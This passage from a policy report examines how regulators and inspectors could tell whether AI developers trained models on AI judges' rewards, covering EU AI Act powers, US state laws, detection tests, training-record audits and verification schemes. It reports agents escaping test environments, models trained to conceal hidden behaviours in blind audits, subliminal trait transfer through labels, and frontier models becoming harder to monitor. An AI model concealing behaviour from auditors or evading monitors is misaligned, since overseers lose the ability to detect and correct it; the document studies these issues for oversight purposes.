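Businesses that build products on the model receive some parts of the form, including the part on data curation, but not the descriptions of training, annotation or synthetic data. The AI Office can get those descriptions on request, and national authorities can get them through the AI Office. Each request must state its legal basis and purpose and cover only strictly necessary items. The Act's confidentiality rules then apply, so the AI Office may learn that a model was trained with an AI judge but not be free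 to disclose it.

Signatories must keep old versions of the form until 10 years after placing the model on the market, according to the law firm AKD's summary, *General Purpose AI Code of Practice*. If a developer changed its judge between versions of a model and updated the form each time, the AI Office could compare the descriptions.

### The Commission's powers since August 2026

On 2 August 2026, the Commission gained the power to enforce these duties. It can demand information, get access to models for evaluation, require corrective measures and impose fines (WSGR Data Advisor, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The percentage sets the maximum for any company with a turnover above €500 million, which includes all the largest developers.

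Article 91, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 91 Power to Request Documentation and Information*, lets the Commission request a developer's existing documentation or "any additional information" it needs to assess compliance with the Act. That condition could limit questions about AI judges. Training on AI feedback is legal in the EU, so the Commission would have to connect its question to one of the developer's duties under the Act.

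The European Commission says in its guidance that the AI Office may verify whether a developer has filled in the template correctly. To check Section 2.5, the office could ask Anthropic which models produced the synthetic data for Opus 5, and whether any of them supplied preferences or rewards. It would find it harder to justify asking how much of the reward came from an AI judge, because the template has no field for that. Developers of the most advanced models also have to manage risks such as loss of control, and the Commission might be able to argue that it needs the figure to assess those risks.

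Article 92 goes further by letting the European Commission evaluate a model, with outside experts if it chooses. In the introduction to its 2026 rules on evaluations and fines, the Commission repeats that it can request access through "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules* reports that a draft also listed model weights and hosting infrastructure. Source code is the most likely of these to reveal where the rewards came from, but only if it includes the training code as well as the code that runs the finished model.

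The Commission first used its powers within a month. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model developers, dates the first requests to 24 August. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August, which was a Saturday, so the earlier date seems more likely.

Mondaq describes two sets of requests. The first went to more than 30 companies that had published no summaries and had not taken part in informal talks with the AI Office. The Commission asked them for summaries and for details of how they comply with copyright law. The second set covered security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of released models, and its recipients included developers of some of the most advanced models.

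By early November the companies had replied to the safety questions and the AI Office was analysing the answers, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). On 6 November, the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about incidents in which their agents had escaped from test environments. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press and that companies sometimes didn't know what their agents were doing. She said formal investigations were possible but did not announce one.

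No request reported so far covers who or what supplied a model's training rewards, but one comes fairly close. According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, the Commission also asked for information about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor. A full answer from OpenAI about Astra's control over its written reasoning would have to cover what graders saw during reinforcement learning, so it could give the Commission a description of OpenAI's judges.

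The Commission would still be relying on the company's account. Uuk also reports on an open letter in which The Future Society and other groups point out that the Act's most demanding duties rest on what developers declare about themselves. The groups want the EU to build the capacity to check those claims. Mätzler notes that the AI Office has opened a channel for whistleblowers, which already gives the Commission one inexpensive way to learn of a false answer about AI judges. An engineer who had worked on a judge would know if her employer's form left it out.

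### State laws in the United States

The main American state laws on frontier AI cover safety plans and incidents. California's SB 53, as enacted in 2025, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, publish a report with each new frontier model, and tell the state about critical safety incidents. It does not require them to name the source of a training reward. The grading errors at OpenAI and Anthropic probably wouldn't count as critical incidents either, since the term covers events such as a loss of control that injures someone. New York's RAISE Act takes a similar approach. An assessor reading Illinois's SB 315, or any other state measure, should look for an explicit duty to describe training methods, because a general duty to publish a safety plan would not reveal whether a developer used an AI judge.

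California's AB 2013 is more relevant because it concerns training data. As enacted in 2024, it requires developers of generative AI to post a high-level summary of their datasets, including any they used for fine-tuning. For labelled data, they must describe the types of labels, but they don't have to say whether a person or a model assigned them.

Developers must also disclose whether they used "synthetic data generation", which the law defines as using seed data to create artificial data with some of the same statistical characteristics. This would cover AI-written practice questions modelled on real ones, but not a judge's score of 4 out of 6, because the score doesn't resemble the answer it marks. If a judge's scores were a developer's only AI-generated training data, the developer could therefore answer no in California but, on the better reading of section 2.5, would have to answer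 yes in the EU.

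## Testing a released model for signs of AI feedback

When documents and legal filings don't show whether a developer trained a model on an AI judge's verdicts, an assessor can test the model. Anyone with an account can collect a closed model's answers. With an open-weight model such as DeepSeek-V4, the assessor can also measure the probability the model assigns to a given text and examine its internal activity. Researchers have used this kind of access to look for AI-written training text, particular training prompts and behaviors learned in training. But no 2026 paper appears to offer a way to tell from a released model whether people, a scalar reward model or an AI judge supplied its rewards.

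### Why a judge leaves so few traces

The model being trained receives a judge's reward only as a number, so a test for AI feedback can work only if AI judges consistently prefer different answers than people do.

Developers try to keep the difference between AI and human preferences small. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026) describes this aim in terms of probabilities. Training on human preferences relies on P_human(y₁ ≻ y₂ | x), the probability that a person prefers answer y₁ to answer y₂ for prompt x. AI feedback replaces this with a cheaper approximation, P_AI(y₁ ≻ y₂ | x), the probability that a language model prefers y₁. If the two probabilities were equal for every prompt and pair of answers, the resulting models would differ only by chance, and no test could tell them apart.

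*Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) reports that, for summaries and helpful dialogue, people had no statistically significant preference between models trained on AI feedback and models trained on human feedback. The models may still be distinguishable, since people can like two styles equally and still tell them apart. The same paper describes human feedback as noisy but not very biased, and AI feedback as biased but not very noisy. An assessor who knew which consistent biases were peculiar to AI judges could test a model for them.

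Many possible signs of AI feedback probably aren't specific to it. People, scalar reward models and AI judges may all favour long, confident, neatly formatted answers, so a model that writes them could have learned to do so from any of the three. A scalar reward model can also pass on an AI judge's preferences, as R1's reward model did after training on V3's labels. Even a human rating may involve some AI judgement. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes research on using AI to help people evaluate complex work, and notes that nobody outside the developers knows how far the most advanced models depend on such methods.

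### Tracing the author of the training text

It is easier to detect that a model has imitated another model's writing than that it was trained on AI feedback. In *Who Taught You That?*, Wadhwa, Shaib and colleagues (2025) had five open models from the Llama, Mistral and Gemma families write training text, then trained copies of GPT-2, a small older model, on each one's output. They tried to identify which of the five models had trained a copy from the copy's text alone.

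The obvious ways to identify a student's teacher failed, but grammatical patterns worked better. A classifier that used only the similarity between the student's and the teacher's texts had an AUC of about 0.52. AUC is the probability that a test scores a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Students' text also wasn't reliably most predictable to their own teachers. For the grammatical test, the researchers reduced sentences to parts of speech, such as determiner, adjective, noun and verb, and used the 50 most common sequences of four as clues. This identified the right teacher roughly 50% to 70% of the time, depending on the task, compared with 20% for guessing.

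The method can identify a model's teacher only if that teacher is on the list of candidates, and teachers with similar training data may leave similar marks. Wadhwa and colleagues also warn that further fine-tuning, or learning from several teachers, could make the evidence less clear, and commercial models have often undergone both.

Other methods need access that an assessor may not have. *Where Did This Sentence Come From?* (2025) compares how probable each sentence is under the teacher and under the student before and after distillation. For a closed model, only the developer has the earlier version. The method in *Knowledge Distillation Detection for Open-weights Models* (Shi, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) needs only the student's weights and the ability to query possible teachers, but they tested it on image models, not language models.

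A teacher model could be easier to identify if its output carried a watermark, a statistical pattern in word choice that someone with the right key can detect. In *Watermark Basins* (2026), a small Qwen model learned about as much from a DeepSeek model's watermarked reasoning as from the unmarked version. But a judge's score, such as 4 out of 6, can't carry this kind of watermark because it contains no words.

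All these methods detect learning from another model's text, not from its judgements. A positive result doesn't establish even claim A, because that model may have written answers without evaluating any. A policy trained on a judge's scores learns from text it wrote itself, so a negative result isn't evidence against claim B.

### Judges that favour their own students

Another approach is to ask several possible judges to grade a model's answers and see which is unusually generous. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, measured this generosity for students with known teachers. They trained one copy of Mistral-7B on answers by GPT-4o and another on answers by Gemini 1.5 Flash, then had both teachers compare the two students' answers. For each student, they calculated

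bias = (win rate from its own teacher − average of both teachers' win rates) ÷ that average

and averaged the result over the two students. If GPT-4o gives its own student a win rate of 60% and Gemini gives that student 40%, the average is 50% and the bias is 20%. The measured figure was 23.6%.

Li and colleagues ran another experiment much closer to claim B. They fine-tuned Mistral on text written by people and had it produce two answers to each prompt. GPT-4o or Gemini picked the better answer, and the researchers then trained Mistral on those choices with DPO. The AI judge contributed labels but no text, and the bias fell to 5.2%. If the average win rate were 50%, that bias would correspond to win rates of 52.6% from the related judge and 47.4% from the other.

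An assessor could easily mistake the effect of AI-written text for the effect of AI labels. In a further experiment, the bias rose roughly in proportion to the share of AI-written examples in the fine-tuning data. If the relationship were exactly proportional, a model with about 22% AI-written examples (5.2 ÷ 23.6) and no AI labels would show the same bias as the model trained on AI labels. Llama 3 illustrates the risk, because Meta fine-tuned it on millions of machine-written examples but trained its reward model on people's preferences. AI-written text on web pages could have a similar effect without the developer intending it.

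The bias also depends on which judges an assessor compares. With GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 as the two teachers, the average bias for the Mistral students was −0.1%, even though each student learned directly from its teacher's text.

*Play Favorites* (2025) finds that GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rate their own answers too highly, while two older Claude models show almost no such bias and Llama 3 8B rates its own too low. Llama and Mistral models don't overrate answers from other models in their families either, so an assessor testing for a Llama judge might find nothing to measure. Where the bias exists, it is small, about the size of a 0.02 difference in score between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. A judge may also prefer a model's answers because they are better, and *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites evidence that a simple comparison of judges' scores can fail to separate bias from real quality.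 An assessor would therefore need an independent measure of quality, which is hardest to get for the tasks where developers most need judges.

The judges in Li and colleagues' study identified their own students' answers with about 30% to 53% accuracy, which is around chance. A small classifier matched answers to the right one of three students 82.4% of the time, so the students' text did contain recognisable marks. But the researchers had trained the classifier on labelled answers from those students. Someone assessing a commercial model has no such labelled answers, because they are still trying to find out how the model was trained.

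Much of the trace is in style and layout. When Li and colleagues had another model rewrite the answers to remove distinctive style, the bias between GPT and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. Good training practice can also weaken the trace. Policies inherit their judges' biases, according to *Judging the Judges*, and combining several judges leaves the biases they share but reduces the individual quirks an assessor needs to identify a particular judge.

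### Traits passed through unrelated data

A judge might also pass on a trait unrelated to the answers it marks, which researchers call subliminal learning. In the usual demonstration, described in *Subliminal Steering* (2026), researchers prompt a teacher model to love owls and then have it write lists of three-digit numbers. A student model trained on the lists becomes more likely to name the owl as its favourite animal. The effect is unreliable, since this version produced meaningful transfer in only one of the four models tested.

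Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, had the student write the numbers and the biased model only choose between them. Both were copies of Qwen 2.5 7B. The student wrote five lists for each prompt, and the researchers scored each list by

Δs = log P(list | judge told to love cats) − log P(list | neutral judge)

The list with the highest score became the preferred answer and the one with the lowest score the rejected answer. The researchers trained one student on these labels with DPO and a second on the same labels reversed. The first student gave the target animal a higher probability than the second did on 82% of questions for cats, 96% for lions and 52% for pandas, where 50% would mean no effect. So a label that only marks one list as better than another can sometimes transmit a trait.

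Magistrali and colleagues compared the model's internal probabilities under two prompts, but developers' judges don't usually work this way. DeepSeek's V3, for example, wrote out a verdict. When the researchers asked the judge to choose between two lists in text, the figures fell to 0% for cats, 12% for lions and 34% for pandas, all in the wrong direction. A judge with the preference trained into its weights did better for lions and pandas but still failed for cats. These were preliminary experiments on one small model, but they suggest that an ordinary judge transmits little in this way.

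Under claim D, the judge is the policy or its predecessor, so the two probably shared many traits before reinforcement learning began. Finding one of those traits in the finished model would not show that the judge was used in training, even though subliminal learning tends to be stronger between models that share an architecture. To use a trait as evidence, an assessor would need one that the judge has and the policy initially lacked, and a version of the model trained without that judge for comparison.

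A tester could learn more if she also had the preference data. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) examines pairs of answers selected to promote a hidden trait. The pairs look unrelated to the trait, yet training on them instils it even in different models. The paper's method can detect such traits in the preference data, but developers seldom release that data with a model.

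### Finding the training prompts

Some methods try to detect whether a model was trained on a particular example. Most rely on models assigning higher probability to text they were trained on. Zhang, Liu and Wei (2026), in *WildTrace*, tested 12 such methods at a realistic scale. They trained an open 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model on 2.15 million question-and-answer pairs, then on 260,000 preference pairs, then by reinforcement learning on 170,000 prompts. For each stage and each of four kinds of task, they tried to tell 250 training examples from 250 similar ones they had held back.

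The best method had an average AUC of 0.529, and its average for the reinforcement learning stage alone was about 0.49. It had no real advantage over classifiers that used only the examples and not the model, which averaged 0.52 to 0.53 when the researchers picked the best one for each task. Methods that also scored text the model generated did no better. Zhang and colleagues warn that good results from small experiments, where a model is often trained repeatedly on the same few examples, don't carry over to training at this scale.

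*From Representation to Readout* (2026) explains why reinforcement learning makes detection harder. The reward never refers to the text of the reference answer, so training doesn't directly make that text more probable, though it can still change how well the model does on the questions. The researchers put 64 test problems among 640 training prompts and held back another 64. Accuracy rose from 14.1% to 17.0% on the problems used in training and fell from 13.2% to 8.8% on those held back. The gap grew from about 1 percentage point to 8, but with so few problems the uncertainty range is about 1 to 16 points.

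More promising methods look at how the model responds to a prompt. *Detecting RLVR Training Data via Structural Convergence of Reasoning* (2026) looks for prompts to which the model's answers have become unusually similar, since repeatedly rewarding similar solutions reduces variety. *Auditing Data Membership in Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Rewards* (2025) also uses the model's behaviour on the prompt, but needs access to its internals. For open-weight models, *Extracting alignment data in open models* (2025) gets models to reproduce post-training data by using the formatting markers that developers introduce at that stage.

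These tests could at most identify the prompts used in training, not who or what scored the responses. Still, if an assessor found that a developer had used thousands of poetry prompts in reinforcement learning, she could infer that something other than a fixed check had judged quality. That would bear on claim B, though a scalar reward model trained on human preferences would fit the evidence equally well. The tests would also have to work on poetry, whereas the research on reduced variety concerns reasoning problems with checkable answers.

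Even someone who has the rollouts may not be able to tell which ones taught the model a behaviour. In *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, Nautiyal (2026) used GRPO to plant a behaviour in a small Qwen model and tested methods for finding its source. Ranking training steps only by gradient size, which determines how strongly a step pushes on the weights, did 4.2 to 4.5 times better than chance. This ranking ignored the behaviour, yet it matched or beat the best targeted method in two of three runs. A trace that seems successful may therefore just identify the steps that changed the model most. Training logs could still record which judge gave a score, but they wouldn't necessarily show what the model learned from it.

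### Blind audits

In a blind audit, one group trains a hidden behaviour or objective into a model, and another tries to discover it. Anthropic held an auditing game of this kind in 2025. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is a larger test that uses 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B. Each was trained to show one of 14 behaviours, such as flattery or secret loyalty to a country, and trained further to keep it from revealing that behaviour.

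The auditor was an AI agent that used Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. It questioned each model at length, then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and another language model judged whether any was right. With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of attempts. Success rose to 58.0% with the most useful extra tool, which had a helper model write many fragments of plain text for the target to continue outside the usual chat format. Tools that examined the network's internal activity helped less, so access to the weights gave little advantage here.

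The agent's success depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. With the best tool, the agent identified more than 80% of behaviours that models had learned from documents describing them. The tool helped much less when models had learned from example conversations, and hardly at all after stronger training not to admit the behaviour. Neither method used a judge's reward, so the results are only a rough guide to how easily an auditor could find behaviour learned from such a reward.

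An audit can show what a model learned to do, but not where its training reward came from. For instance, a good auditor might notice that Kimi K2 sounds too certain, which Moonshot attributes to its rubrics. Without Moonshot's report, the auditor couldn't tell whether this came from the rubrics or from human raters who liked confident answers. The success rates also don't measure false alarms, because all 56 models had a hidden behaviour. An assessor of commercial models needs to know how often the agent would report a hidden behaviour in a model without one.

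### From the reward to the scorer

*Insights from the Inverse* (2024) comes closer to the reward itself. Researchers trained a reward model to recognise toxic comments and used it to fine-tune language models. They then applied inverse reinforcement learning, which works backwards from a model's behaviour to a reward that would explain it, and compared this inferred reward with the original reward model. The experiment concerned safety, but the same idea could in principle apply to a capability reward and so bear on claim C.

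This method would not establish claim B. If a person and an AI judge both reward short, accurate summaries, the method would recover the same preference whichever of them supplied the reward. An assessor could compare the recovered reward with the choices of several known judges, but she would have to include the right judge and rule out the possibility that the model learned the preference by imitating that judge's text.

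Companies that sell access to a model can sometimes see others using it as a judge. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using Claude through fraudulent accounts to improve their own models. It linked more than 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek, including rubric-based grading tasks that "made Claude function as a reward model for reinforcement learning". Anthropic says it used data attached to the requests to trace them to specific researchers at DeepSeek.

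If Anthropic is right, this supports claim B for some DeepSeek training run, and it adds a judge that DeepSeek's reports on V3, R1 and V4 don't mention. But Anthropic is a competitor, and it could see DeepSeek's requests but not what DeepSeek did with the answers. DeepSeek could have used the grades to filter data or evaluate a model. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* also calls DeepSeek's use quite small. Even if each of 150,000 exchanges had graded one answer, they would have covered only about 293 training steps of 512 answers each, while R1-Zero's training took 10,400 steps. If a developer runs the judge on its own computers, no outside supplier has a record of it.

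### What a test result would be worth

Suppose someone developed a direct test for claim B that detected 80% of models trained on an AI judge's scores or labels and gave a false alarm for 10% of the others. These error rates are invented. How informative a result was would depend on how common such training was. The table shows results for 1,000 hypothetical models, first with 95% of them trained this way, then with 5% after a ban.

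| | 95% use AI feedback | 5% use AI feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Used it, positive result | 760 | 40 |
| Used it, negative result | 190 | 10 |
| Didn't use it, positive result | 5 | 95 |
| Didn't use it, negative result | 45 | 855 |
| Chance of use after a positive result | 99% | 30% |
| Chance of use after a negative result | 81% | 1% |

In the 95% case, a negative result barely supports the developer's claim to have used no judge, because 190 of the 235 models that pass did use one. The 95% figure is also invented, but AI feedback is much cheaper than human feedback. Lambert puts the 2026 price of a single preference at a dollar or more from a human and less than a cent from an AI. At those prices, labeling R1's 66,000 preference pairs would cost at least $66,000 with people and less than $660 with a model.

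After a successful ban, a positive result would be wrong about 70% of the time. Reducing false alarms would help more than detecting every offending model. If the test detected all 50 offending models but still gave false alarms for 10% of the others, a positive result would be right 34% of the time. With 80% detection and 1% false alarms, it would be right 81% of the time.

If a second test had the same error rates and its errors were independent of the first test's, two positive results would raise the chance that the developer used AI feedback to 77%. The errors probably wouldn't be independent, because a model that had learned from a lot of AI-written text could test positive on both even if its developer hadn't used AI feedback.

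To measure the real error rates, a regulator would need models with known training histories. It could train copies of one base model on the same prompts, with rewards from people for some copies, a scalar reward model for others and an AI judge for the rest. It would also have to vary the amount of AI-written text in the earlier training data, since such text is a likely cause of false alarms. Using small models would make this affordable, but as Zhang and colleagues found for training prompts, a test that works in a small experiment may fail on a model trained at full scale.

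Even the imagined test could help a regulator decide which models to inspect. After the ban, it would flag 135 of the 1,000 models, including 40 of the 50 offenders. An inspector would find most of the violations by checking the training records of those 135 models instead of all 1,000.

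## Inspecting training records, code and computing

An inspector admitted to a developer's offices can read the program that computed the reward and see whether it called a language model, instead of inferring the reward's source from how the model behaves. That would mostly settle claims B to D, as long as the records cover all of the training and belong to the model on sale.

An inspector first needs a list of every checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights) from the pre-trained base to the released model, along with any teacher the model learned from and any reward model that scored it. Without this list, she would miss the judges behind models like V4 and R1.

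### The records, in order

| Record | What it can establish | How a gap would show |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Reward configuration and code | Whether the developer set the run up to use a judge, and where the verdict went (claim B) | The code calls a program that the developer hasn't supplied |
| 2. Judge prompts and rubrics | What the judge rewarded (claim C) | The logs refer to a rubric whose text is missing |
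| 3. Rollout logs with scores | That a judge scored answers, and how much the scores counted (claims B and D) | Steps are missing, or the parts of a reward don't add up to the total |
| 4. Model versions | Which model judged (claim D) | The logs say only "latest judge" |
| 5. Staff interviews | Which runs led to the product, and where other records are | Accounts conflict with the logs |

An inspector reads the configuration first because it is short and shows what to look for in the logs. In *VeriGraph* (2026), a paper on agents that analyse data, each reinforcement learning prompt comes with a type of judge prompt, either for question answering or for research. Anyone who read that configuration would suspect that training used a judge, even before reading any answers.

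A configuration shows only what engineers planned, though, and they often change the plan during a run. *FSPO* (2026) addresses this with "receipts" for each training run, which record the exact version of the source code, whether it had unsaved edits, and a digest of the configuration. A digest is a short fingerprint that changes if any character in the file changes. If the developer logged a digest at launch, the inspector can compare it with one computed from the file in front of her.

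The prompts and rubrics show what the judge was for. When a rubric covers both capability and safety, its weights show which was meant to count more, and inspectors can check the logs to see which accounted for more of the difference in scores between answers.

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning after pre-training, recommends keeping a log that would also be useful to an inspector. Each entry records the run, the step, the answer's text, the total reward, the contribution of each part of the reward, and the version of the reward code. The log is meant to help developers see which part of the reward a policy exploited and rescore old answers when the code changes.

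The same guide allows developers to log only a sample of training rollouts if there are too many to keep, so missing entries don't prove concealment. The inspector should ask for the sampling rule and test it. Suppose the developer says it kept one rollout in 20 at random, and its list of training prompts includes creative writing. If the log contains no creative writing, either the stated rule or the list is wrong.

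To check claim D, inspectors need to know which checkpoint of the judge gave each score. A product name isn't enough, because a judge can change during the training run, as Kimi K2's critic does.

The inspector interviews staff last, so that the questions can address specific gaps in the records. An engineer may remember that the team restarted a run with a new judge, or that another group labelled the preference data. Her memory alone would be weak evidence, but it may lead the inspector to a record that confirms or refutes a claim.

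### Measuring the judge's share

With the separate parts of each reward, an inspector can calculate how much of the training signal came from the judge. One reasonable measure, for a group of answers to the same prompt, is

share of a part = covariance of that part with the total reward ÷ variance of the total reward

The covariance is high if the part tends to be large when the total is large. When the total is the sum of its parts, the shares always add up to 1. Suppose a test suite and a judge each contribute up to 1 point:

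| Answer | Tests | Judge | Total | Total − mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.8 | 1.8 | +0.8 |
| B | 1 | 0.4 | 1.4 | +0.4 |
| C | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | −0.4 |
| D | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | −0.8 |

The variance of the total reward is 0.4. Its covariance is 0.3 with the tests and 0.1 with the judge, so the tests supplied 75% of the signal and the judge 25%, though both had the same nominal weight. The inspector could average these shares over the whole run, leaving out groups with tied totals because the model learned nothing from them. The average would describe the rewards rather than what the model learned from them, but lawmakers could still use it to set a limit on AI feedback.

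### Re-running part of the training

Logs can be wrong, so the inspector should reproduce some of them:

1. She picks rollouts at random from every part of the run.
2. She scores them again with the declared reward code and the declared judge.
3. She compares the new scores with the logged ones.
4. For a few training steps, she applies the logged rewards to the checkpoint before the step and compares the result with the checkpoint after it.

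The scores won't match perfectly, because a language model can give different verdicts on the same answer. She can measure this variation by having the judge mark the same answers twice. If its pass-or-fail verdicts are the same 94% of the time, the new verdicts on a sample of 500 rollouts should match the log about 94% of the time, give or take 2 percentage points. A match rate of 75% would suggest that a different judge, prompt or version of the code produced the logged scores.

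Developers already have reasons to do something similar. *Policy-Verified Self-Training* (2026) recommends replaying a model's attempts through the reward check before training begins. In its experiments, the replay exposed rules that blocked legitimate actions. Those rules had wrongly flagged 26 of the 71 training attempts that succeeded but counted as violations. The check used fixed rules, which give the same result every time, so a replay with an AI judge would be noisier.

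The fourth step matters most for claim B because it connects the scores to the weights. It also takes little computing if the developer kept the right checkpoints. Repeating 10 of R1-Zero's 10,400 training steps would take about a thousandth of the computing used in the original run.

None of this works if the developer wrote the log to mislead. *Auditability Is Not One Property* (2026) describes a ledger in which each entry's digest depends on the previous entry, so that altering an old entry breaks the chain. A verifier also repeats each recorded action and checks that it leads to the same state and reward. According to the paper, these checks show only that nobody changed the records afterwards, not that the logging software recorded the run accurately or that the training procedure the developer describes produced the records. Repeating the weight updates helps with the second problem,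 since invented rewards would normally lead to a checkpoint that doesn't match the developer's.

### Proving a training history without publishing it

An inspection like this requires the developer to show somebody nearly everything. Since 2023, researchers have proposed ways for a developer to prove how it trained a model while revealing less.

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes that a verifier obtain snapshots of the weights that chips log during large training runs. The verifier would then ask the developer for a "training transcript" that would produce each snapshot, consisting of the training data, the settings and a series of checkpoints. A developer would probably find it very hard to construct a false transcript that led to exactly the same weights. According to the paper, the scheme faces obstacles because the developer probably won't want to hand over its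 transcript and repeating a whole run costs as much as the original.

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, coined the term "Proof-of-Training-Data" for any procedure by which a developer convinces a verifier of which data produced a set of weights. In one of their methods, the developer commits to the run's random seed before training, so it can't pick one later to fit a false account. Another uses the tendency of models to briefly fit recent training data unusually well. If the model was trained on a batch, a checkpoint saved soon afterwards should predict that batch better than expected. Their methods caught every known attack on proof-of-learning, an earlier family of proofs.

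Reinforcement learning makes such proofs harder. As with the tests on released models, detecting that an answer was in the training data doesn't show who scored it. Training also makes poorly scored answers less probable, so the second method could wrongly suggest that they weren't in the data. Choi and colleagues' definition could still cover reinforcement learning if the verifier counted rollouts and rewards as data.

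*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) takes a broader approach that suits judges better. It separates checking that developers describe their declared uses of computing accurately from checking that there are no undeclared uses. In one of its six layers of verification, physically secured chips would reproduce samples of the declared work and check that all declared work adds up to the total indicated by power meters and other sensors. Developers would also have to declare the computing a judge uses to mark answers, and the chips could reproduce samples of that work too. If a developer left it out, the totals might not match, though a small judge's computing could fall within the measurement error.

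*Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) describes a shared training run in which separate participants generate rollouts and validators check that each rollout came from the right version of the policy. For every token, the system condenses 32 of the model's internal values into a four-byte sketch, with some tolerance for differences between chips. The coding experiments used test results and valid syntax as the reward, with no judge involved, but the same technique could tie each of a judge's verdicts to one version of the judge, as claim D requires.

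These methods could be combined for reinforcement learning with a fixed judge. If the judge changes during training, the verifier also needs the judge's checkpoints. A model the size of Kimi K2, with about a trillion parameters at two bytes each, takes up about 2 terabytes. Saving it at every step of a 10,000-step run would take 20 petabytes. Saving it at every hundredth step would take 200 terabytes, but the verifier could then reproduce scores exactly only near the saved steps. V4 is an easier case because the policy is also the judge, so the verifier needs only one set of checkpoints.

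### What computing records show on their own

An inspector might get only computing records, such as chip hours, power use and network traffic. She could use them to estimate how much computing went into generating text and how much into updating weights. She might also notice a second model running alongside the one being trained.

This illustration uses invented token counts. A training step has 512 rollouts, as in R1-Zero's training, each with 6,000 tokens of reasoning and a 1,000-token answer, so the policy generates about 3.6 million tokens per step. The judge receives the answers without the reasoning, plus 800 tokens of prompt and rubric, and writes 300 tokens per verdict.

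| Arrangement | Judge calls | Tokens read | Tokens written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed check | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One overall score per answer | 512 | 0.9 million | 0.15 million |
| Ten criteria, each in a separate call | 5,120 | 9.2 million | 1.5 million |
| Every pair compared, 16 answers per prompt | 3,840 | 10.8 million | 1.2 million |
| Every pair compared, 8 answers per prompt | 1,792 | 5.0 million | 0.5 million |

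The last row has the same number of rollouts, spread over 64 prompts instead of 32. Eight rollouts per prompt is realistic, and *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) used that number in its experiments.

Reading or writing a token takes about two operations per parameter, and training on one takes about six. If the judge is as large as the model being trained, giving each answer one overall score uses about 7% of the computing in a training step. Comparing every pair of answers in groups of 16 uses about 45%, though a developer could reduce this by storing and reusing the judge's computations on text it has already processed. A judge with a twenty-fifth as many parameters as the model being trained would use about 0.3% to give each answer one score, which an inspector could hardly detect with a power meter.

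Heavy use of a second model is therefore a reason to ask questions, but light use isn't evidence that there was no judge. Computing records also omit the criteria, so they can't establish claim C.

### Safety monitors look much the same

An inspector who finds a language model reading every rollout may have found a safety monitor, like the ones OpenAI uses on Astra, rather than a judge. In the illustration, a monitor that read both the reasoning and the answer would read about 4 million tokens per step and write 0.15 million. A judge would read fewer tokens than that if it gave each answer one score, and more if it compared pairs.

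Whether a judge was given the model's reasoning doesn't reliably distinguish the two jobs either. Developers may intend to withhold the reasoning from judges, but OpenAI searched and found graders that had been given it. A developer could also use the same model, with the same prompt, for both jobs.

An inspector can distinguish a judge from a model that only monitored the run by tracing in the code whether the model's verdicts go into the reward. The inspector can then test this on a logged training step by reversing half of the verdicts and recomputing the update. If the model was a judge, the advantages change and so does the update, whereas a monitor's verdicts leave the update the same.

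Some arrangements fall in between. *VeriGraph* excludes a rollout from the update if the agent never submitted an answer or never used a tool successfully. Software applies this rule, but a developer could instead let a monitor exclude rollouts that look dangerous. The monitor would then shape training without giving a score, much like a data filter, which supports claim A. If the developer subtracted points for each alert, the monitor would be a judge under claim B, even though it was there for safety.

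### The access outsiders have so far

Until recently, outside evaluators mostly tested models that were nearly ready for release. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, tested GPT-5.6 Sol this way. According to METR (2026), OpenAI provided the final model through its ordinary API, along with the model's raw reasoning and answers to a questionnaire. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published text. This kind of access can't settle claim B, because it doesn't include the reward code.

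In September 2026, Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Apollo Research argued for such access on safety grounds in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), noting that the failures behind the Hugging Face attack arose long before any final version existed. The argument applies even more directly to rewards, because developers use them only before release.

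Anthropic has gone further than OpenAI. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team had begun to receive "employee-like access". According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*, the team's six researchers have company laptops and internal tools roughly like those of Anthropic's own risk assessment staff. Anthropic gave up the right to block METR's reports. It can ask METR to remove only certain kinds of information, including details of model architecture, and METR can tell readers what kind of information it removed.

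That team could probably answer claims B to D for a Claude model, if its tools have access to the training code. But METR's job is to assess risk, and it may have no reason to publish where the rewards came from. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* describes Accenture as Anthropic's first embedded evaluator. Accenture is in a weaker position because Anthropic pays for its work and the two companies already run a joint business group.

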